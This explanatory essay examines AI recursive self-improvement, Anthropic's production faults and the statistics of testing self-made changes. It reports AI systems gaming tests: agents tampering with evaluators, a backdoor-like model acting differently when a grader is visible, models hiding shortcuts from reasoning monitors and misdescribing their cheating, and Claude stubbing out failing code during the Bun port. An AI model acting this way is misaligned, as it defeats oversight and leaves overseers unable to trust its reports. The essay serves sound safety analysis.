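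*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two agents that read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at choosing which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and at abandoning one that had failed. When they reviewed their own drafts, they often found the same faults as the human reviewers but largely failed to fix them. Both spent less than half of their budgets, so lack of money was not the problem. The paper argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with easily verified results.

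Anthropic could still be getting a large speedup despite these failures. A company's agents don't need to choose good hypotheses if its researchers can choose them and leave the experiments to the agents. But the company's speed still depends on how fast those researchers can decide what to test.

### When gains compound

Suppose researchers measure progress in doublings of what a model can do with a fixed amount of computing. After each doubling, the better model makes research *g* times as fast. The easy ideas have gone, however, so the next doubling takes *h* times as much work. If the latest doubling took a time *T*, the next one takes

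$$T_{\text{next}}=T\times\frac{h}{g}$$

Progress speeds up if *g* is larger than *h* and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before:

| Months needed | No help from AI (*g* = 1) | Below the threshold (*g* = 1.25) | Above the threshold (*g* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 18 | 14.4 | 9 |
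| Third | 27 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 40.5 | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| All four | 97.5 | 64.4 | 32.8 |

In the middle column, AI cuts the total time by a third, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so all future doublings together would take 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. An endless series of improvements can't happen in four years, so something the model leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would eventually stop the acceleration.

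METR's estimate doesn't show which column Anthropic is in. Progress may have doubled because *g* is larger than *h*, or because the company went from using agents very little to using them heavily, which it can do only once. Anthropic also keeps adding chips and staff, while the simple model holds both constant. Better evidence would be several successive generations of models that each speed up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

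Economists are working on more realistic versions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (listed in METR's *Notes*, July 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In an earlier post for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

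The value of *g* may also fall over time. Amdahl's law, which explains why a much faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training, applies to organisations too. Suppose AI makes 80% of the research work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at the old speed. The whole process becomes about 3.6 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). Even if the AI's share took no time, the process would be only 5 times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers now produce more code than people can easily review.

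Anthropic replies that a small human share still allows large gains. If people did only 5% of the work, the gain could be at most 20-fold. It also points out that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making systems larger and fixing what breaks, and agents are good at this kind of work. But experiments also need time on chips, and OpenAI expects that computing could become a tighter constraint as agents remove other delays.

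### Yampolskiy's limits and Turchin's multiplication

Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that even a system far above the threshold would run into limits. Software needs hardware, and physics limits how fast any machine can calculate and how much it can store. More intelligence also stops helping on some problems. For instance, no program can play checkers better than one that already plays perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain other problems in general, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Many more problems probably take so much computing to solve exactly that only better hardware would help.

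These limits are real, but they are little help in predicting the next few years, because today's computers are far from the limits of physics and AI research is not close to being solved, as checkers has been. Even so, the trend in the right-hand column of the table can't continue forever, for the reasons Yampolskiy gives.

Turchin argued that a system might become very powerful even if no single kind of improvement went far or compounded. An AI can improve in its hardware, learning, code and several other respects. He thought that returns would diminish in each, but the gains would multiply together. If new chips do twice as much work per dollar, better code uses them 1.5 times as efficiently, and a new training method needs half as much computation, a company gets 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 times as much from the same budget.

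Multiplying the gains works only when each one applies to the whole process. Suppose a program spends half its time on each of two calculations. If engineers double the speed of both, the program runs twice as fast, not four times. Many of the gains that agents make speed up different parts of the same program, so multiplying separate guesses for all of them would give far too high a total. This is one more reason for caution about Turchin's 10³³.

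His argument still matters for AI companies because it shows that rapid progress is not proof of recursive self-improvement. A sixfold gain from three unrelated improvements requires no feedback loop, and a company could repeat it if people or agents kept finding new methods.

### The sceptics' case

Much of the most dramatic evidence comes from AI companies, and sceptics can explain much of it without runaway self-improvement. Counts of code measure only quantity, and staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The tests with the largest gains have a fixed goal and results that can be measured quickly. When Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues removed those advantages, agents did poorly. People still supplied most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. The clearest sign of faster progress comes from one year of data from one company.

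This is a good argument against the claim that AI can already build its own successor, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't make that claim. It is weaker as a prediction, because the two studies tested models from mid-2026, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. METR found no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

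The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first 26%, but they will probably be harder, because the company is likely to have started with the tasks that agents do best. The wide range in OpenAI's success rates also suggests that some of the remaining work is much harder.

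## Why a harmful change can look harmless

Anthropic's engineers already produce more code than they can easily review, so tests and automated reviewers have to catch most of the faults. These checks can miss a harmful change for four main reasons. The change may work in every situation the tests cover but fail in others. It may improve what the evaluator measures while worsening something it doesn't measure. It may alter the evaluator, or the evidence the evaluator relies on. Or it may cause trouble only in combination with other changes, or when the system uses it very often.

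A harmful change can look harmless without any bad intent, but a capable model could also hide one on purpose, which would make it even harder to find. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out in 1984 that reading a program's source code isn't enough to show that the program can be trusted.

### Six faults at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence comes from two accounts Anthropic has published of its own mistakes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the software that runs Anthropic's finished models for users. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers faults from spring 2026, mainly in Claude Code, a scaffold around Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or Claude wrote the faulty changes, but they passed the same kinds of checks that a self-modifying system would rely on.

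| Fault | Start | Days until a fix | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 30 | Investigation after users complained |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 8 | The same investigation |
| Loss of the likeliest next word | 25 August 2025 | 10 for one model, 18 for another | The same investigation, then more complaints |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 34 | Users' complaints |
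| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 | Complaints, then over a week of tracing |
| Word limits on Claude's messages | 16 April 2026 | 4 | Broader tests during the investigation |

In both years, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. The faults overlapped and affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. In 2025, the company's privacy rules also slowed its engineers down by limiting which conversations they could read.

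### Right on the tests, wrong elsewhere

The patch that made every coupon in the online shop worthless passed its tests because none of them checked an ordinary discount. Real software has far more tests, but they still don't check everything.

The deletion fault came from a change meant to reduce computation. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Anthropic's servers no longer had the conversation in their cache and had to process it again. Anthropic decided to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, so that there would be less to process. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later step of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and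 made odd choices of tools.

Several people and automated reviewers had read this code. It had passed tests of its separate parts and of the whole program, and Anthropic's staff had used it in their own work. The bug appeared only when someone left a session for an hour and then continued it for several steps. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

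The bug came from the interaction of three parts of the system, so it was hard to spot by reading any one of them. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change and all the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, but not on the older Opus 4.6.

The stray characters came from a faulty server setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a test scores only the final result, a model that corrects itself can pass even though users see the errors along the way.

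New weights can have the same problem. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that this model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, did no worse than the ordinary one on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Someone who ran only those tests would have approved it. But when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible, the model would do things it had otherwise refused to do.

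The experiment exaggerated a problem that Anthropic had found in its normal training. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report, the company reviewed the training environments it was using and found that more than 10% had exploitable, broken or badly configured tasks. It used 80 exploitable ones for the experiment.

### Better on the measure, worse on something else

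In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, the new setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default, so the company eventually restored the old default.

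This is only a partial example of an unmeasured harm, since Anthropic had measured some loss of quality and accepted it, but misjudged how much it would matter to users. An automatic evaluator can make the same mistake, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give speed. Under the formula that Robeyns and colleagues used for their self-editing agent, cutting the average time from 250 to 100 seconds adds 0.125 to the agent's usefulness score. Solving ten fewer tasks in every hundred subtracts 0.05, so a change that did both would count as an improvement.

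The word limits are a clearer case. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

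A 3% drop on one test is small enough to dismiss easily as noise. It appeared only when someone chose the right test, whereas the saving in words was obvious immediately. An agent that edits its own prompts to save tokens could easily make many changes like this.

### Altering the evaluator or its evidence

Sakana's false speedups relied on a fault already in the evaluator. A change can also create such a fault, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments removed the markers that a detector needed.

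*When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports an experiment that tested coding agents built on four leading models with 24 versions of a sorting task, some of them impossible. When the task was impossible, the agents often tampered with the evaluation to pass, sometimes even when the instructions forbade it. They often admitted that their approach was dishonest. Such admissions are useful because a monitor, usually another model, can read an agent's reasoning and flag them.

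Google has measured how training can weaken monitoring of a model's written reasoning. It analysed a small run that put direct training pressure on that reasoning. Under such pressure, a model can stop mentioning its shortcuts even if it still takes them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by counting words associated with cheating, fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

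Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the 26% figure, 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a similar run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the silence. Google had not used the run for any product, and thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors.

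Following that policy may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model's outputs close to those of the original model. The penalty had much the same effect as the pressure in Google's run, even though it was not aimed at talk of cheating.

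### How often models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of its self-funded safety tests. One test measures how often agents exploit a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

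These rates matter for self-modification because a change that exploits the tests is more likely to pass them than an honest one. Suppose 4.1% of an agent's proposed changes cheat and always pass, while 30% of its honest changes pass. The share of cheating among the changes that the system keeps is then

$$\frac{0.041}{0.041+0.959\times 0.3}\approx 12\%$$

If the easy improvements run out and only 5% of honest changes pass, the share of accepted changes that are cheats rises to 46%, even though the agent is no more likely to try to cheat than before. Unlike a cheat on a single task, a cheating change that passes stays in the system and can affect its later work.

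The real share could be much lower, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that gave the agents a chance to cheat, and many coding tasks may offer no easy way to cheat. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

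Asking the agent about a change afterwards is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. The institute counts as cheating any shortcut that breaks the rules or goes beyond the task, whether or not the model means to deceive. When asked about it later, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

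A model's score can mislead people whether or not the model intended it to, though its intentions matter for other reasons. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes this point about tests in general, saying that if a model passes in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the test may not be measuring what people think it is.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. For more than three weeks, it affected only 0.8% of requests. Then, on 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests.

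The problem affected some users much more than this average suggests, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then usually picks one of the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers traced the problem to parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently and so ranked different words as most likely. They fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

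But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. The errors depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and how engineers had set up the model. Even turning on debugging tools could change the result, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

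Removing a workaround after fixing its cause is normally good practice, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object. But old code may prevent problems that nobody, including its author, knows about. An agent that tidies its own code could make the same mistake, especially if its evaluator rewards shorter or faster programs.

### What a low reversion rate can't show

Most changes are harmless, and faster AI-assisted programming doesn't necessarily cause more problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted did not rise. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, Google reports that with Gemini 4 Argon in its coding tool Antigravity,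 code submissions by agents rose by more than 35% while rollbacks fell by nearly a third.

Developers also keep a history of their code, so they can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic did this for several of the six faults. It can also restore earlier weights if it has saved them. When it saw signs in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat, it rolled the training back three days, according to ITmedia.

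This is good evidence that AI-written code doesn't routinely break things in obvious ways. It is much weaker evidence against hidden harm, because developers revert a change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change. They may also repair a fault by writing new code, as Anthropic did with the misrouted requests and the deleted reasoning, and a reversion rate doesn't count those repairs.

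The reversion rate can even stay the same while more harmful changes remain in the code. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, of which 4 are harmful, and it finds and reverts 2 of them. With AI it makes 200 changes a month, of which 16 are harmful, but its reviewers are busier and it finds and reverts only 4. The team reverts 2% of its changes in both cases, but the harmful changes left in the code rise from 2 to 12 a month. The result from He and colleagues doesn't suggest that this happened at the company they studied, but a reversion rate alone can't rule it out.

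Undoing a change also gets harder with time, because later code may depend on it. Some effects remain even after developers restore the old code. If a faulty tool has published a private file, deleting the tool won't make the file private again. If a company used faulty training code to build a model, correcting the code doesn't change the model's weights, so the company may have to retrain it.

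## Why self-made changes are hard to test

A system could avoid many hidden faults by making only changes it had proved to be improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes in detail how such a system would work, but the design remains theoretical.

### Proving that a change helps

The Gödel machine starts with one program that works on its task and another that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite both. It also starts with axioms, or statements assumed to be true. These describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, how the outside world may respond, what earns a reward, and the machine's own initial code. The machine's utility, *u*, is normally the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

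The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this statement:

$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

The machine switches once it has a proof. The right-hand side covers every rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch globally optimal, provided the axioms don't contradict each other.

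The searcher looks for proofs by running short programs that write them. Each program *w* has a probability *P*(*w*), which is lower for longer programs. In round *i*, every program with a probability of at least 1/2ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ × *P*(*w*) steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets 1 step in round 3, 2 steps in round 4 and 128 steps in round 10. A program with a probability of 1/1,024 gets its first step in round 10. Because every run has a step limit, a program that never halts can't block the search, and any program that does halt eventually gets enough steps to finish.

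Finding a useful program can take a very long time. If the program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 10, its probability is 1 in 10²⁰, and the search may take about 10²⁰ times as many steps as the program itself. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can speed up its own search, but the original, slow searcher must first find a proof that the change is worthwhile. Some of these proofs may be easy, such as one showing that making part of the searcher twice as fast is worth the small effort.

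The axioms are a bigger problem for an agent built on a language model. To prove that a line viewer will help, the agent would need axioms describing how the model responds to shorter extracts and which files users will ask it to edit, and nobody knows how to write these.

A proof also covers only the property someone thought to state. For example, it is easy to prove that patch B never makes the shop's order total negative, even though the patch makes every coupon worthless.

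### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a general limit on checking programs. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. For any program Q that leaves files alone, someone could write a new program that runs Q and deletes the files if Q finishes. A perfect checker could then be used on the new program to find out whether Q ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no program can work this out in every case.

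The theorem still allows many useful checkers, because a checker can return "don't know". A system could reject every change it can't prove safe, though this would also rule out some good ones. People can also prove things about particular programs, as Google's experts did for AlphaEvolve's edits to FlashAttention. Engineers can make proofs easier, for instance by running a program where it has no access to files.

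Schmidhuber considers the theorem mostly irrelevant in practice, because it concerns programs that handle infinitely many inputs, and a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. He is right that the theorem doesn't forbid useful proofs, but there can still be far too many events to check each one. He also accepts that in some situations the machine could never prove that any rewrite was useful.

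### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described another obstacle to proof. Suppose a parent system acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and it wants to build a faster child that also uses T. The parent can't check all the child's future proofs in advance, since the child is supposed to find proofs that the parent hasn't found. It needs a general guarantee that for any statement φ,

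$$\text{if T proves } \varphi,\ \text{then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. Let φ be "0 = 1". The guarantee then amounts to "T never proves that 0 = 1", which means that T is free of contradictions. T could prove this only if it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless. So the parent can't prove that the child's reasoning is sound, even though both reason in exactly the same way.

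The parent may be able to prove that a weaker formal system is sound and build a child that uses the weaker system. But the child would need a still weaker system for its own child, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial ways around this.

Löb's theorem is also an obstacle for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. That is true if the machine finds such a proof, but the theorem makes the proof harder to find when the rewrite's benefit depends on the new program's own proofs being correct.

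Systems that judge their successors by tests, as all the current ones do, avoid this obstacle but have to deal with chance.

### How many tests a small gain needs

Turchin gives an example from chess. If a programmer expects a new version of a chess program to be 1% better, confirming this takes more than 10,000 games against the old version, with a result such as 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses.

Winning 5,050 of 10,000 games would not confirm that the new version is better. If the versions were equally good and no games were drawn, the number of wins would vary around 5,000 with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. An equally good version would therefore win at least 5,050 games, one standard deviation above even, about 16% of the time.

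Researchers usually want a result at least 1.96 standard deviations from even, which equal versions produce in only 5% of comparisons. If the new version wins a share 0.5 + *d* of the games, the number of games required is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5}{d}\right)^2$$

For a win rate of 51%, *d* is 0.01 and *n* is about 9,600. With that many games, a version that truly wins 51% of the time has only an even chance of passing, because its result is as likely to fall below 51% as above it. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which gives about 19,600 games.

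Turchin's imagined result is a win rate of 50.5%. Confirming that rate takes about 38,400 games, or 78,400 for an 80% chance of success, because the number of games needed quadruples each time the gap between the win rate and 50% halves. He says a home computer takes about a day to compare two chess programs. If it plays 10,000 games in that day, 78,400 would take about eight days.

Coding tasks cost far more than chess games. Detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 45%, again with an 80% chance, takes about 1,530 tasks for each version, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing one version would cost about $9,000. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number needed, and detecting a larger rise, from 40% to 60%, takes fewer than 100 tasks per version. But a system that has already made the easy improvements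 will mostly be looking for small ones.

An average also hides rare failures. Turchin points out that two AIs can have the same average performance even if one is consistent and the other occasionally fails badly, a difference that matters a great deal when the AI is driving a car. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 has a 94% chance of not appearing in a test of 60 tasks. A test needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of revealing the fault at least once.

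Measurement gets harder still when an AI outperforms people, because there may be no tasks of known difficulty left. Turchin suggests having copies of the AI compete, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games. This shows which copy is stronger, but it may not reveal a weakness they share.

### Luck in choosing the winner

Self-modifying systems test many versions and keep the one that scores best, so luck distorts their results more than it would if they tested only one. Suppose 80 equally good agents would each solve 40% of tasks in the long run. If each attempts 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/60), or about 6 percentage points. The highest of the 80 scores will on average be about 2.4 standard errors too high, so the best-scoring agent will seem to solve about 55% of tasks instead of 40%.

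The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this effect by testing its most promising agents on 200 tasks, and its 30-point gain is too large for luck alone to explain. The problem is more serious for the many published gains of only a few points.

The usual remedy is to test the winner on held-out tasks, which weren't used to find or choose it. The lucky agent would average about 40% on them, because its luck doesn't carry over to new tasks.

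Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. If developers run ten equally good finalists on the same 60 held-out tasks and report the best result, that score will be about 10 points too high. Even a test that only accepts or rejects each version gradually leaks information, because the system uses the last result to write its next version.

A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much difference this can make. To be 95% confident that every agent's score is within 10 points of its true success rate, it is enough to use

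$$n=\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2\times 0.1^2}$$

tasks, where *K* is the number of agents. One agent needs 185 tasks, and 80 agents written in advance need 404. If each agent depends on the earlier verdicts, *K* has to include every agent that the system might have written. With two possible verdicts in each of 80 rounds, that is about 2⁸⁰ agents, and *n* rises to nearly 3,000.

This is a worst case, and a real search would probably exploit the test much less thoroughly. Developers can also keep a held-out test useful for longer by using it rarely, revealing only whether a version passed, and replacing old tasks with new ones.

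### When a learner keeps its guarantees

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) also count everything a system could become. They ask when a program that changes how it learns can still rely on a limited number of examples.

In one example, a learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. The polynomial's degree is its highest power of *x*, and a higher degree lets the curve cross zero more often. A polynomial of degree *d* can sort any *d* + 1 different numbers in any way. With 20 examples, a learner that has reached degree 19 can therefore match every label, even if the labels are random, so its perfect score is no evidence that it will sort new numbers correctly. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves its score could easily end up in this position.

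The capacity of a family of rules can be measured by the largest number of examples it can sort in every possible way. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying learner can always learn from a limited number of examples, whatever the data are like, if and only if the capacity of everything it can reach has a fixed limit. They propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on independent validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

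The proof assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, and the analysis mostly covers learners that change one part of themselves at a time. Coding agents don't meet these conditions, since they reuse their tests and can edit several parts at once. Learning can also succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new data. The theorem is therefore a better reason to distrust scores on old data than to expect self-modifying agents to stop learning.

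*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. If an agent can increase its own capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer affect how it behaves in new situations. For example, an agent corrected 100 times for sharing private files might learn 100 exceptions instead of a general rule, and it would then pass any test based on those 100 cases.

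### How faults accumulate

Even careful testing lets some faults through, and a self-modifying system makes many changes. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault after 80 changes is

$$1-0.99^{80}\approx 55\%$$

If each change a system makes to its own code has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault after 500 changes is more than 99%. Keeping that chance below 5% over just 80 changes would require a fault rate of no more than about one change in 1,560. These figures assume that faults occur independently and that nobody repairs them.

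Another difficulty, Yampolskiy notes, is that a general-purpose system that gets better in one area may get worse in another. Developers should therefore test the old abilities as well as the new one after each change. Turchin quotes him as writing that "No change is strictly an improvement", but some changes are, such as one that makes a kernel give identical results in half the time.

One response is to keep checking old changes. Schmidhuber describes an earlier method, the success-story algorithm, in which a learner occasionally reviews its changes to itself and undoes those that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate at which it earns reward. This can remove a change that looked good at first but did harm later. However, it can't detect a fault that doesn't affect the reward, and a bad change may survive because a good one came soon after it.

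### Whether testing must grow exponentially

Turchin argued that an AI needs exponentially more testing as it becomes more complex, because the number of its possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Without that testing, it would accumulate more bugs at each stage and become unreliable.

No test suite can cover every combination of settings once a program has many of them. A program with 30 on/off settings has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Testing one per second would take 34 years, and every additional setting would double the time.

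But many faults depend on only one or two settings, and finding those takes few tests. Each test sets all 30 settings at once, so it covers 435 pairs of settings. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair. The number of tests grows much more slowly than the program does, so 14 are enough for 1,000 settings.

Testing takes more work when more settings must combine to cause a fault. The fault that made Claude Code repeatedly delete its earlier reasoning involved three parts of the system, so tests of every pair could easily have missed it. Language models are also harder to test thoroughly than programs with a list of settings, because no one can list every prompt that people might write.

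Turchin's claim holds only if a system's parts can all affect one another. Engineers can limit these interactions by separating the parts and restricting what each can access. But a self-modifying system may undo that work if its evaluator rewards shortcuts between parts and doesn't account for how hard they are to test.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

These calculations hold only if the evaluator remains reliable. If a system can edit its own tests, deleting a difficult test raises its score just as solving it would, and is usually easier. For this reason, Lenat had to prevent EURISKO's rules from modifying part of its code.

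*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies the problem mathematically, for agents that can change their own goals. An agent that simply maximises its reward at each step has an incentive to replace its goal with an easier one. The incentive disappears if the agent predicts the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current goal. For example, an agent whose goal is to fix bugs would predict that it would fix fewer of them if its only goal became empty bug reports.

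The Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. Developers of a coding agent could similarly check any proposed change to its tests against the old tests and have a person review it.

The 2016 result assumes that the agent knows what its changes will do, which isn't true of current systems. An agent that protects its original goal also keeps any flaws in that goal. For example, if the original tests don't cover privacy, an agent that preserves them will still not check its changes for privacy problems.

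File permissions can keep an agent from editing its tests, but the evaluator may also rely on logs that the agent can change, as the detector in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did. A safer evaluator would run the code itself and save the results where the agent can't change them.

### The port of Bun

With a strong existing test suite, AI can make very large changes safely enough for everyday use. Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in December 2025, and Claude rewrote it in May 2026. Claude Code runs on Bun, so Claude was replacing part of the software underneath its own scaffold.

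*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator and Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner was tired of memory bugs that Rust's compiler can often catch before a program runs. He ran up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

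The copies translated each file and then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At least two other copies checked each writer's code for bugs, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. These reviewers caught several serious mistakes in code that compiled without errors. In one, the program released a piece of memory that it was still using elsewhere, then released the same memory again.

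When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite's success. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made almost 1.4 million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that he skipped or deleted no tests and checked by hand that they were running.

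The tests still missed some faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every version of a program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the released version. One `debug_assert!` contained a step needed to update web pages while a developer was editing them, so the updates worked in the debugging version but failed in the released one.

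In another case, Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Only a test on an enormous project would have revealed the mistake.

Bun (2026) released the Rust version to the public on 20 August. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list at least 15 more regressions that first appeared in the August release. One made some web requests time out too early, and another could cut off the end of a download. The August release also added many features and fixed over 2,900 issues, so the translation may not have caused all of the regressions.

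In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust these tests with a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley created Zig and had a strained relationship with Bun, but the objection is a good one. Rust's compiler partly addresses it by ruling out many of the memory bugs that the tests had missed, but it can't check whether a limit should be 64 or 2,048.

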